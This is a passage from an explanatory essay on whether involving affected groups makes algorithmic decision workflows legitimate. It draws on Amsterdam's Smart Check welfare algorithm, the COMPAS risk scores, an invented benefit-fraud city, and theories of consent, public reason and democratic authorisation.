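# Participation by Affected Groups and the Legitimacy of AI Workflows

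## What an AI workflow is and what it means for one to be legitimate

Participation by affected groups in AI governance means that people whose interests an AI system affects help shape its design and use. Public bodies and companies now rely on AI to help decide who gets a loan, which patients enter a care programme and whose welfare claims are investigated. The people subject to these decisions rarely chose the system and often cannot avoid it. Letting them help shape it is a popular remedy, and its supporters commonly say that it makes the system more legitimate. That could mean that people will accept the system more readily, or that those who run it gain a better right to do so. Either can happen without the other, which accounts for much of the subject's difficulty.

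### The workflow and the choices in it

An AI workflow is the whole process by which people and AI systems reach a decision, including the purpose, the data, the model, the threshold for action, human review and appeal. The model is a program that turns information about a case into a score or label. People make choices at every step, and an early choice can matter more than anything the model does later.

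In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out welfare applications that seemed to deserve a closer look. The city tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then dropped it. Smart Check is a good case to learn from because the city disclosed so much about it. Journalists obtained the code and had the city run tests for them, and Lighthouse Reports published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

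Somebody first had to choose a purpose. City officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those they investigated. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not instead build an algorithm to find people who qualify for assistance but never apply.

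A purpose is too vague for a computer to learn from, so designers pick a target variable, something measurable that the model predicts instead. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that decision-makers mostly settle for a "target of convenience", one they can easily get data for. Police forces have records of arrests but not of all crimes, so a model meant to predict crime ends up predicting arrests. Amsterdam's target was the label "investigation worthy". The city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation, so the model learned, at least in part, what past officials had found suspicious.

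The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers in the ordinary process flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries, so the sample was far from random. Officials also chose the 15 features, the pieces of information about an applicant that go into the score. They included assets and earlier benefits but left out gender, nationality and age.

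The city had to choose the score at which an application would go to an investigator, and it chose 0.56. A lower threshold catches more faulty applications but exposes more blameless people to demands for bank statements, summonses and home visits. Statistics can show the size of this trade-off but not which side deserves more weight. In the pilot, the model flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports suspected that the city had set the threshold too low.

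The city also had to decide what counted as treating groups fairly, and two possible measures gave opposite results. An early version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants, so by this measure it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But 39.6 percent of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3 percent for non-Dutch applicants, which meant Dutch applicants fared worse by the second measure. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

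Employees then reviewed the flagged applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision on the benefit. The city could therefore deny that it was automating decisions. How much this should reassure an applicant depends on how often the first employee disagreed with the label. The city trained its staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output.

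The last step, appeal, gives the workflow contestability, which is the ability of a decision subject (a person about whom the workflow decides) to challenge a decision or a rule and have it corrected. Designers can remove contestability unintentionally. Barocas and colleagues describe a system for allotting home care whose form asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. When software accepts only the answers its form allows, people may know exactly what has gone wrong but have no way to record it.

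### An invented city

Arguments about legitimacy are easier to test on a case with no disputed history, so the example here is invented. A city of 500,000 adults plans to score 10,000 benefit claimants for possible fraud, and it asks some of them for their views on the plan. Officials would investigate claimants with high scores and could stop their payments.

The 10,000 claimants are the workflow's decision subjects. The affected groups are wider and include everyone whose interests the workflow affects, such as the children of a claimant whose payments stop by mistake or the taxpayers who fund the benefits. Because claimants are only 2 percent of the city's adults, a large majority of the city could approve the plan without the support of anyone the workflow will score.

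### Believing in a power and having a right to it

The German sociologist Max Weber contributed most to the study of legitimacy as a belief. In *Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) wanted to explain why people obey. He thought that habit, personal advantage and loyalty account for some obedience, but that even together they are an unreliable basis for lasting rule. Rulers normally also need "the belief in legitimacy". People may hold that belief because the rulers took office under legal rules, because tradition sanctifies their position, or because a leader seems to have extraordinary personal gifts. Weber's purpose was to describe and classify such beliefs, so it did not matter to him whether they were correct.

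He also saw that obedience is poor evidence of belief, since people may submit "because there is no acceptable alternative". This describes welfare claimants fairly well, because someone who needs the payment will go through the scoring whatever she thinks of it. The invented city could therefore learn very little about claimants' beliefs from a low number of complaints or refusals.

Perceived legitimacy, the kind Weber studied, is the belief that a power is rightful, which surveys and experiments can measure. A power is normatively legitimate if it is morally permissible for someone to hold it and use it over others. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) criticize writers on automated decisions for repeatedly answering questions about moral permissibility with evidence about public opinion. They observe that someone who calls police use of facial recognition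 to identify suspects illegitimate is making a claim about the practice, and could go on making it even if everyone else approved.

Claimants in the invented city could be wrong in either direction about whether the city may rightfully use its system. Suppose officials tell them that an experienced caseworker studies every flag carefully. This reassures claimants, and most of them call the system rightful. In fact, the caseworkers approve each flag within seconds, and nobody ever overturns one. The city then has perceived legitimacy that it does not deserve.

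Suppose instead that the elected council has debated and approved the plan, caseworkers do study the flags, and a claimant who finds a mistake can get it corrected. Suppose too that these conditions make such a power permissible, which philosophers dispute. Claimants who remember an earlier scandal may still not believe any of this, in which case the city has normative legitimacy without perceived legitimacy. Real safeguards do not reliably produce belief. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that even a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

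Some theorists resist such a sharp split. David Beetham held that a power relationship is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). This test is more demanding than a poll. In the first version of the invented city, claimants approve because they wrongly think caseworkers are careful. The city would fail Beetham's test by the claimants' own standard, however well it did in the survey. But the test cannot protect people whose standards are too low, say because years of bad treatment have led them to expect little.

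Public belief about legitimacy is often wrong in practice. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect worse with automated systems, because computers seem objective, companies keep the workings of their products secret, and people stop questioning a service once they depend on it every day. Perceived legitimacy still matters, since public disapproval can force an institution to change, and an institution that people do not recognise as rightful may be unable to govern. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the word "legitimacy" only for this public recognition and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown crisis of legitimacy. He is right about the danger, but such a crisis would show only that people reject the AI's power, and they might be wrong to reject it.

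### Who, how and what

If a poll cannot establish normative legitimacy, it is tempting to look for it in the quality of the system: the model is accurate, it treats groups equally, the law allows it. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, offers a way to see what such claims leave out. Of any power one can ask what ends it serves, how its holders use it, and who holds it. Good ends answer only the "what" question. When some people have power over others, Lazar argues, the power itself raises objections from freedom, equality and collective self-government, even if its holders mean well. (Theories of what could answer those objections differ a good deal.)

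Observers disagree about whether Smart Check was accurate. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method in the pilot, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found more investigations and hardly any improvement in picking the right cases. Even if the city's account is correct, the model's accuracy would only answer a "how" question. Stone and Mittelstadt ask the reader to imagine a friend who is hopeless with money. Even if you invest brilliantly, care about your friend, and would make better decisions about the friend's finances than the friend does, you are not entitled to take over those finances.

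Although accuracy alone never gives anyone the right to run an AI workflow, a workflow can be too inaccurate to be legitimate. A model with random outputs, for example, would be arbitrary, and nobody could justify using it to stop a family's income.

Similarly, a city could equalise errors between groups in a system that it should not be using at all. Barocas and colleagues give the example of facial analysis used for oppressive purposes, where closing the gap in error rates between racial groups would not answer the objection. They therefore ask whether a system is legitimate before asking whether it is fair. Fairness also raises the "who" question again. Amsterdam's two measures gave opposite results for the same model, so somebody had to choose between them, and one can ask what entitled that person to choose.

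Legality comes closer to legitimacy, because law often settles who may hold a power. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a company that hires and fires under the laws of a legitimate government may need no further authorisation. But legality and legitimacy can still differ. Private firms are often legally free to make arbitrary decisions, as Barocas and colleagues note, yet people would not tolerate a lender that decided by coin toss. Existing legal powers may also not cover new arrangements. If the invented city buys its model from a company and the company's engineers set the threshold, a statute that lets the city check for fraud does not obviously give those engineers any say over who gets investigated.

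There is no agreed vocabulary for the three questions. Stone and Mittelstadt tie legitimacy to the "who" question, while Lazar uses "procedural legitimacy" when asking how people use power. These usages overlap, since Stone and Mittelstadt allow that a rightful holder can lose legitimacy by exceeding the limits of the power. Normative legitimacy, as defined earlier, covers both holding a power and using it. The emphasis on "who" is still useful because well-meaning institutions skip that question most easily. Amsterdam, for example, ran bias tests and a human rights assessment. But according to the Pulitzer Center, Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start, and felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

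### Voice and influence

Participation might therefore affect who holds power as well as how they use it, depending on what participants can do. Participation means taking part in shaping a workflow, in ways that range from answering a consultation to holding a veto. It can offer voice without influence. Voice is the chance to state a view before a decision is final, whether or not the view affects it. Influence is the ability to change the decision through one's input. If the invented city collects claimants' comments after it has signed the contract and fixed the threshold, the claimants have no influence over either, even if officials listen to them.

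Influence is a capacity, so claimants with real votes on a committee have it even when they lose a vote. Getting their way doesn't prove that they have influence. If they ask for a higher threshold and the city had already decided to raise it, their request changed nothing.

Amsterdam shows how hard it can be to judge how much influence an affected group has. In the autumn of 2021, about two years into the work on Smart Check, the city took it to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered the experiment a threat to fundamental rights and disproportionate to the problem, since only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The developers responded by removing variables that might discriminate, including age, and the city went ahead with the pilot.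 The council had voice throughout and some influence over the list of variables, but it did not stop the pilot, even though its main objection was to using the algorithm on people at all.

In November 2023 the alderman in charge of social affairs ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The council had asked for this twenty months earlier. By then the alderman also had troubling results from the pilot and a recommendation from de Zwart to stop, so we can't tell from the outcome alone how much the council's advice influenced the decision.

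## Identifying the power that needs justification

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the city using an algorithm on welfare applicants at all. The city could have answered that its officials were investigating applications long before they had the Smart Check algorithm. If they already had the right to do that, it isn't obvious why a program that helps them choose whom to investigate needs a new justification. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that it needs one when it creates a new power relation.

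### New decision-makers and new powers

They define power as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests. On their account, legitimacy always concerns both someone who holds power and someone subject to it. A single workflow can therefore contain several powers, each of which needs its own justification. The official who acts on a score has power over a claimant, and so does the engineer who designed the score, if the design affects what happens to the claimant.

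Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a company's lawful power to hire and fire doesn't need to be approved again merely because software now helps to exercise it. But automation can bring in new decision-makers, typically outside experts who in effect make policy choices. It can also change what existing decision-makers can do. Either change creates a new relation, which the old justification may not cover. Johannes Himmelreich, a critic of calls to democratise AI, denies that AI needs new legitimation when it joins a system that was already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the novelty of the relation matters, not the amount of coercion.

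Suppose officials in the invented city have always scored suspicious claims on paper, using their own checklist. A program that adds up the same points changes nothing important. If the city instead buys a model from a company whose engineers choose what counts as suspicious, that company gains power over claimants. And if the program lets officials score all 10,000 claimants every night, rather than a few hundred a year, the city's own power has grown, even if its staff wrote all the code.

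The test is vague between such clear cases. Almost every tool has a maker, but nobody thinks the company that makes an office's spreadsheet software rules over benefit claimants. Stone and Mittelstadt limit their concern to choices that "substantively affect" people's interests, which leaves open how large the effect must be. It helps to ask whether an outsider's choice could change who gets investigated, and whether any official would notice if it did.

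The test also applies to systems that are not AI. The Michigan Department of Corrections planned to start testing a new way of classifying prisoners on December 1, 2026. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that a prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move, how closely staff supervise him and which courses he can take. The department brought in Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation, to help develop the system, which will use continuously updated data instead of data that staff collect at set intervals. Recidiviz denies that AI does the classifying, and *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026) describes the system as a rules-based algorithm. Someone still has to write those rules. There is a good case that Michigan has created a new power relation, both because an outside organisation helped to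 design the system and because the department can now reassess prisoners continually. The department expects its predictions of violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, but it did not explain the figure. Even if the figure were well supported, a prisoner could not learn from it who chose the rules or what entitled them to choose.

### COMPAS and its vendor

Stone and Mittelstadt use the example of COMPAS, software that scores how likely a person is to commit another crime. A private company, Northpointe (now Equivant), developed it, and American courts and corrections agencies have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and supervision. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that when officials began using it to help decide whom to detain before trial, Northpointe gained an influence that had previously belonged to the state. The judges' power also changed, because they could now rely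 on a score whose workings they could not see.

The company made many choices. A factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019) describes one version of its pretrial scale, which Northpointe's researchers built from the records of felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. They used "subject matter knowledge" to pick 38 candidate variables, covering areas such as criminal history, housing and employment, and then narrowed these down statistically. They also chose the outcome to predict, "pretrial misconduct", and defined it as either missing a court date or being arrested for a new felony, so a defendant who forgot a hearing counted as a failure just as one arrested for robbery did. They set the cut points between low, medium and high risk, which put half of all cases in the medium group.

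The researchers left age out of a revised scale, and its predictions became slightly less accurate. Statistics can measure that loss, but deciding whether to accept it to avoid judging defendants by their age requires a value judgment. Elected legislatures debate such questions, but here a company's research department made the decision. The company published the factors in the scale but not their weights, and its contracts barred it from naming the two California counties that used the scale.

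Public agencies kept some of the choices. A COMPAS score ranks a person against a comparison group, and each agency selects its own group, according to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). Someone who scores 4 out of 10 looks less risky than 60 percent of the group. The same answers could produce different scores at an agency that compares people with prisoners and one that compares them with people on probation. Claimants or defendants who want to influence such a system would need to know which choices the agency makes and which the vendor makes, or they may direct their effort at an official who can't make the change they want.

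Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in Wisconsin, where the corrections department had selected it in 2012 for its own officers. Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this among the reasons for refusing probation. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret. Writing for the state's supreme court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) rejected the argument. She wrote that Loomis could check the recorded answers about his criminal history and argue that the score was wrong. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it required a written warning to judges that COMPAS was not developed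 for sentencing.

Officials had thus applied a tool used for one kind of decision to another. Permission to use a score for planning an offender's treatment doesn't obviously extend to sentencing him, so the test should be repeated for each new use. The court did supply some authority, since it is entitled to say what judges may do with a score. But it was deciding whether Loomis had received due process, not whether Northpointe was entitled to decide how much his arrests should count. The court also could not have assessed Northpointe's decision. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available".

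Northpointe could reply that it only gave advice. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with such scores in about 10 percent of cases. If the company only gave advice, it had less power than its list of choices suggests. But agreement in the other 90 percent could mean that staff reached the same view independently or that they deferred to the computer. Finding out would require comparing decisions made with and without the score.

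### Why competence is not a right to decide

When the court ruled, Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of how well COMPAS predicted reoffending among its own population. Even if it had, with excellent results, Northpointe would still be like the investor in Stone and Mittelstadt's example, who is brilliant but has no right to take over a friend's finances. Some philosophers disagree, and hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative.

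Your friend's savings are your friend's own business, but benefit fraud costs other people money, so a claimant can't insist that the city leave the matter to her. Somebody has to make rules that bind everyone. The example shows only that being good at making those rules doesn't settle who should make them.

An institution also doesn't always have to stop using a power it has no right to. Stone and Mittelstadt point to laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime was illegitimate, but preventing murder was reason enough for it to enforce those laws. Similarly, a hospital might discover that nobody with authority approved the program that ranks its emergency patients. It may be right to keep the program running that night if switching it off would lead to deaths, but it would still need to get proper authority for the program or replace it.

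### Consent

The most familiar way to give someone a right over you is to consent to it. If I judge that giving up some of my freedom is in my interest, the power I create extends my freedom rather than violating it. Private companies rely on this reasoning whenever they ask customers to accept their terms. But consent has this effect only if it is informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt think that consent to automated systems is often neither.

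People can't consent to a system they have never heard of, and institutions often don't say when they are using one. Those who do know about it may be unable to learn how it works, because the company keeps it secret or because the model combines more variables than anyone can follow. Even with a technical explanation, a claimant would arguably also need to know what data the designers used, how officials act on the scores and what is likely to happen to someone like her before she could make a considered choice. Better disclosure would solve part of this problem, but some people will never understand a complex model well enough, however good the explanation.

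Consent is voluntary only if the person has a reasonable alternative. A defendant cannot choose another court if his uses a risk score. In other settings, there may be many providers who all use similar software. An alternative may also be impractical, such as a public school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away for a child to attend. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) calls agreement in such conditions "the appearance of consent produced by the absence of alternatives". Poor and marginalised people usually have the fewest alternatives, so if consent were the only standard, they would be the most likely to end up under illegitimate systems.

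Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can work for less consequential systems, where it is reasonable to expect people to go without the service, but not when the stakes are high. This may be slightly too pessimistic. The invented city could let claimants choose between the model and an experienced caseworker, with the same benefits either way, so nobody would have to give up her income to refuse the score. The choice would be real only if caseworkers took no longer than the model and officials didn't treat a refusal as suspicious. But even then the claimant would have consented only to the method, not to the city's power to investigate her and stop her payments, which she can't opt out of.

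Consent is also personal. If twelve of 10,000 claimants help design the model and are all happy with it, they have not consented on behalf of the other 9,988. Their work may still justify the model in some other way.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

If actual agreement is out of reach, perhaps it is enough to justify a power by reasons that everyone could accept. The philosopher John Rawls developed this idea under the name of public reason. He observed that reasonable people disagree about important moral and political matters because the questions are hard and people's experiences differ. He also held that reasonable people propose only rules they would endorse themselves. He concluded that political power is legitimate only if those who hold it use it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. They must be able to defend those essentials by appeal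 to widely shared beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science. Equal political rights and freedom of speech pass this test, but a religious doctrine fails it because some reasonable citizens don't share it.

Reuben Binns extended the idea to algorithms. In Stone and Mittelstadt's account of his proposal, public reasons give decision-makers and the people subject to their decisions common ground when they disagree, and so limit what decision-makers may legitimately do. The invented city could tell claimants that it wants to protect the money that pays for benefits, a reason they can accept even if they dislike the system. It could not defend the model by saying that poor people are naturally dishonest.

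This requirement rules out a lot, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that it can't settle the detailed questions designers have to answer. An algorithm needs an exact threshold, which shared reasons rarely provide. Rawls confined the requirement to constitutional essentials and other fundamental matters because he thought agreement was much easier to reach on those.

Suppose that 300 of the invented city's 10,000 claimants are committing fraud. With a low threshold, the model flags 1,200 people, 240 fraudulent and 960 blameless. With a high threshold, it flags 400 people, 150 fraudulent and 250 blameless. Blameless people whom the model flags are false positives, and fraudulent people whom it misses are false negatives. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 90 more fraudulent claimants and subjects 710 more blameless ones to an investigation, or about eight for each additional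 fraudulent claimant caught. Everyone can accept that the city should protect public money and should not harass innocent people, and still disagree about whether eight is too many.

Stone and Mittelstadt use the harder case of predicting reoffending, where a false positive may keep a harmless person in jail and a false negative may release someone who commits another crime. (They swap the two labels, but the mistake doesn't affect their argument.) Reasonable people will weigh these errors differently because they disagree about how much imprisonment damages someone's work, health and family, and how much crime harms a community.

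The errors may also fall on different people. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The software wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Equality before the law is clearly a public reason for the county to worry about such a pattern, but it doesn't determine how many additional crimes the county should risk in order to detain fewer harmless people.

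A defender of public reason might answer that it was only meant to exclude indefensible thresholds, not to pick a single one. That seems right, and public reason is useful as a limit. It is more useful in two kinds of case that Stone and Mittelstadt set apart. First, some systems may have become so important that they belong to the basic structure of society, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued, and so raise the fundamental questions Rawls had in mind. Second, a small, fairly uniform group, such as the members of a profession, may share enough beliefs to settle more of the details. In most other workflows, several thresholds will remain defensible and somebody will have to choose one.

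### Equal influence over the decision

According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), democratic approaches try to fill this sort of gap. When nobody can show which rule is correct, a fair say in choosing the rule is supposed to provide a political justification in place of the missing theoretical one.

Stone and Mittelstadt's version instead objects to power that lets some people decide for others, because it makes them unequal. The objection is not to restriction as such, since any shared rule will restrict someone's freedom. Democratic authorisation removes the inequality by giving people equal influence, meaning that everyone has the same capacity to affect the outcome. It does not guarantee good results. A city may democratically choose a threshold that is too low, and a company might have picked a better one.

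Strictly equal influence seems to require everyone to vote on everything, which is impractical for a system that scores millions of people. But elected representatives have far more influence than their voters. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow a reply from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, which is to keep representatives dependent on voters. Citizens should choose representatives in free and fair elections, based on clear policies that bind the representatives once elected, and should be able to contest what they do in office. Many states already have institutions that come close to this, so Stone and Mittelstadt would use existing legislatures and regulators before creating new bodies. The requirements are still demanding. An elected council has hardly authorised a system if its members learn about it in the month its pilot begins, as one Amsterdam councillor did.

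Many people also doubt that voters or politicians should decide technical questions. One could reply that legitimate power requires accepting some inaccuracy, but Stone and Mittelstadt admit that few companies would agree to that. Their better reply is that democratic bodies need not make the technical decisions. Legislatures decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, and leave insurers to calculate premiums within those limits. Lawmakers could regulate algorithms the same way.

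It is hard to tell which decisions are technical. Bradley mentions an Ohio statute that told the state's corrections department to select a single validated risk assessment tool, for uses that included sentencing. Ohio's elected lawmakers therefore approved the use of risk scores, which they would not have done if the department had simply bought a tool on its own. But a tool can be validated only against a definition of what it should predict. If its makers count a missed hearing and a new felony as the same failure, they can validate it against that definition. For the insurance model to work, lawmakers would have to make such choices themselves, at least defining the outcome and the acceptable balance of errors, and leave engineers to find the best way to meet those requirements.

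Social inequality is a further problem, because people with more money, education and time have more influence even when everyone has one vote. No real democracy achieves equal influence. Stone and Mittelstadt respond that legitimacy comes in degrees: the closer a procedure comes to equal influence, the more legitimate its decisions are, although some procedures fall so far short that they confer no legitimacy. This is a sensible answer to anyone who would reject democracy for being imperfect, but it does little to help an official decide whether a particular procedure is good enough.

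Equal influence also requires deciding whose influence should be equal. If every adult in the invented city has the same influence over the fraud model, the claimants together have 2 percent of it. Where prisoners can't vote, a legislature could authorise a system like Michigan's without giving the people it classifies any influence. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, set a more demanding standard, under which representative communities must have the standing to "consent, contest, or refuse". In the city, this standard could protect claimants from the indifference of the other 98 percent. But a power of refusal would also give them much more influence than other residents, including those who pay for the benefits, so it would need a justification beyond equal influence.

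### Which standard suits which workflow

Stone and Mittelstadt think the right standard depends on the kind of power and the burden of legitimising it. Consent is the natural choice for a private service with low stakes, such as an app that recommends clothes, provided the company explains what it does and customers can easily go elsewhere. A public body could also rely on consent for something minor and optional, like book suggestions from a city library.

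When a private decision matters more, as in lending or hiring, a customer's or applicant's agreement proves little. A lender that uses software within existing law may need no further authority, because a legitimate legislature has already given it the power to lend. If the software gives the lender or its supplier a substantially new power, lawmakers or regulators should decide whether to allow it and on what terms. Large online platforms are a difficult case because they are private businesses that may govern much of what people see and do. If a platform has become part of the basic structure of society, its fundamental rules need public reasons, and the detailed choices those reasons leave open also need democratic authorisation.

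High-stakes public workflows, such as fraud detection, bail and prison classification, most clearly need democratic authorisation. The people subject to them can't leave, and the choices involve trade-offs that shared reasons don't settle. Public reasons still limit what a majority may authorise.

Stone and Mittelstadt add that an institution is never obliged to find a way to legitimise a system, and that in many cases it would do better to abandon it. If the vendor of the invented city's fraud model refuses to tell the elected council what the model predicts and how often it is wrong, the council can't make an informed decision to authorise it, and the city should not buy it.

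## Deciding what participation is meant to contribute

Suppose the vendor answers the council's questions and the council votes to buy the model. The invented city then has democratic authorisation for its fraud checks, although claimants are only 2 percent of the electorate. Whether it should also involve claimants directly depends on what it expects their involvement to add. Claimants may know things that would improve the model. The city may owe them a hearing because they are the equals of the people who decide about them. Or they may need some control over officials who could otherwise treat them as they please.

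Advocates of participation often give several reasons for it together. *The Right to AI* (2025) makes four "overlapping" arguments for community participation, based on democratic legitimacy, social justice, epistemic autonomy and the data that people produce. Such reasons are worth separating because they call for different kinds of participation, and a city can fully satisfy one while ignoring the rest.

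### Knowledge that designers lack

According to the epistemic argument, a workflow improves when its designers learn what affected people know. Suppose the city's model counts three changes of address in a year as a sign of fraud. Claimants could explain that people who lose a tenancy often move between friends' homes and temporary rooms for months. A designer with a secure home might never think of this. The training data would not reveal the mistake if past investigators also found frequent moves suspicious.

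Claimants must know something useful and be willing to tell officials about it. Someone who is sleeping on a sofa and hasn't declared it may not be willing. The designers must be able to act on what they hear, and there must be no easier way to find out, such as asking a housing charity.

Steingrüber and Baum, in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that defenders of participation should compare it with expert decision-making at its best. Experts may well have biases that harm some groups, but defenders need to estimate the size of that risk and show that participation would avoid it. They also need to address cases where people seem to vote against their own interests. Showing that claimants would improve one particular model is therefore easier than showing that participation usually produces better systems.

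A more ambitious version of the argument relies on the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is more than one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For three voters, that chance is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or about 65 percent when *p* is 0.6. For 101 voters with the same *p*, it is about 98 percent. But if *p* is 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2 percent of the time. The result also depends on independence, because 101 people who all took their opinion from the same newspaper article would be no more reliable together than any one of them alone.

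Steingrüber and Baum accept that weaker assumptions can sometimes replace these, but they see two further problems. First, experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. Second, the theorem presupposes that a correct answer exists, whereas many people want a democratic decision because they doubt that there is one. There is a correct answer to how often evictions force claimants to move, but people can doubt that there is one about the threshold, where the city must decide whether catching one more fraudulent claimant is worth about eight needless investigations. That question may have a correct answer, but the city would have to assume so in order to appeal to the theorem.

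The epistemic argument is therefore most convincing for the facts of claimants' lives, and the city can learn those without a vote. One claimant who explains about the sofas may be more useful than a thousand who tick a box to say whether they like the model. Interviews, paid testing or a careful reading of old complaints might be enough, and the city could stop when it learned nothing new.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, object to justifying participation by its good results, because anything that gets better results could then replace it. They cite Holm, who argues that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm used in referral decisions. On that view, patients would have no claim to a say in the algorithm unless their input made it more accurate or fairer.

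### Being heard as an equal

Wielinga and Buijsman want a justification that does not depend on results alone, and look for it in the relationship between decision-makers and the people they decide about. They begin with work by Meyerson and Mackenzie on courts. A judge who listens to people and shows concern for them supports their self-respect by conveying that they have standing in their community, while a judge who ignores them undermines it even if the verdict is correct. Besides voice, people need what this literature calls benevolence, meaning that decision-makers are willing to consider their needs and show that they are. Wielinga and Buijsman infer that institutions need a systematic way to include affected people when developing and introducing AI.

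The argument that participation matters apart from its effect on outcomes draws some support from experiments in which people rate procedures that give them a voice as fairer, whatever the outcome. This is evidence only about perceived legitimacy, since an official who takes notes and then discards them might produce the same feeling. The argument also needs a moral premise, that people who live under a power are entitled to be treated as equals and that deciding about them without listening denies them this. Most people would accept the premise for a court hearing, but it is less obvious for a general rule. Legislatures pass tax laws without hearing every taxpayer, and few taxpayers feel humiliated. The premise is more plausible when a rule singles out people whom others already distrust, as a fraud score for benefit claimants does.

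Their other argument, which does not depend on surveys, draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. She held that a just society lets people develop and express their abilities and take part in determining their actions and the conditions under which they act. She called institutional constraints on self-development "oppression" and institutional constraints on self-determination "domination". Wielinga and Buijsman think that many AI systems dominate people in this sense, because they shape what people can do without giving them any control. They mention Dutch municipalities, where civil servants have developed such systems without a policy decision by elected politicians. In their view, a system that an elected government orders would not dominate its subjects, but it could still oppress groups whose perspectives nobody heard. The council's vote in the invented city would therefore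 not rule out oppression.

Wielinga and Buijsman derive two requirements: participants must represent the people whom the system affects, especially groups that already suffer oppression, and decision-makers must give their views due weight. Participants' views can receive due weight without prevailing, since Wielinga and Buijsman hold that inclusion matters even if it has no effect on the outcome. The city could listen to claimants' case for a higher threshold, find a good reason against it and leave the threshold unchanged. But if officials had made up their minds before the meeting, they would only have pretended to consider what claimants said. The relational argument thus seems to require that participants be able to influence the decision as well as express their views.

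Participation can also wrong the people who take part. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who describes how institutions exploit the knowledge of marginalised people. For example, a committee of claimants might spend months helping a company introduce its product more smoothly and gain nothing for claimants. Officials might also demand proof that participants cannot give. When people of colour describe microaggressions (small, often ambiguous slights), listeners sometimes expect them to prove that each one was not a misunderstanding. A claimant also may not feel free to decline an invitation from the office that pays her benefits.

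Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants, letting them choose which issues to discuss, and recording their views so that others can check what effect those views had. They would also focus participation on decisions about whether and how to use a system, because design work takes more effort and is more likely to serve someone else's goals. They think it is unfair to ask for participation when it can't be effective, and that officials should then learn about people's needs in other ways, such as informal conversations.

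### Control over the people who listen

A city that followed all this advice could still drop it next year. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, regard this as a basic flaw in participatory design as companies and public bodies now practise it. They use the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, which differs somewhat from Young's because it concerns whether people are at the mercy of someone else's will. A benevolent dictator treats his subjects well, but they cannot make him continue. Similarly, if developers decide whom to invite, which suggestions are relevant and when to stop listening, participants depend on their goodwill. The developers give up no power, and they can now advertise that they consulted people.

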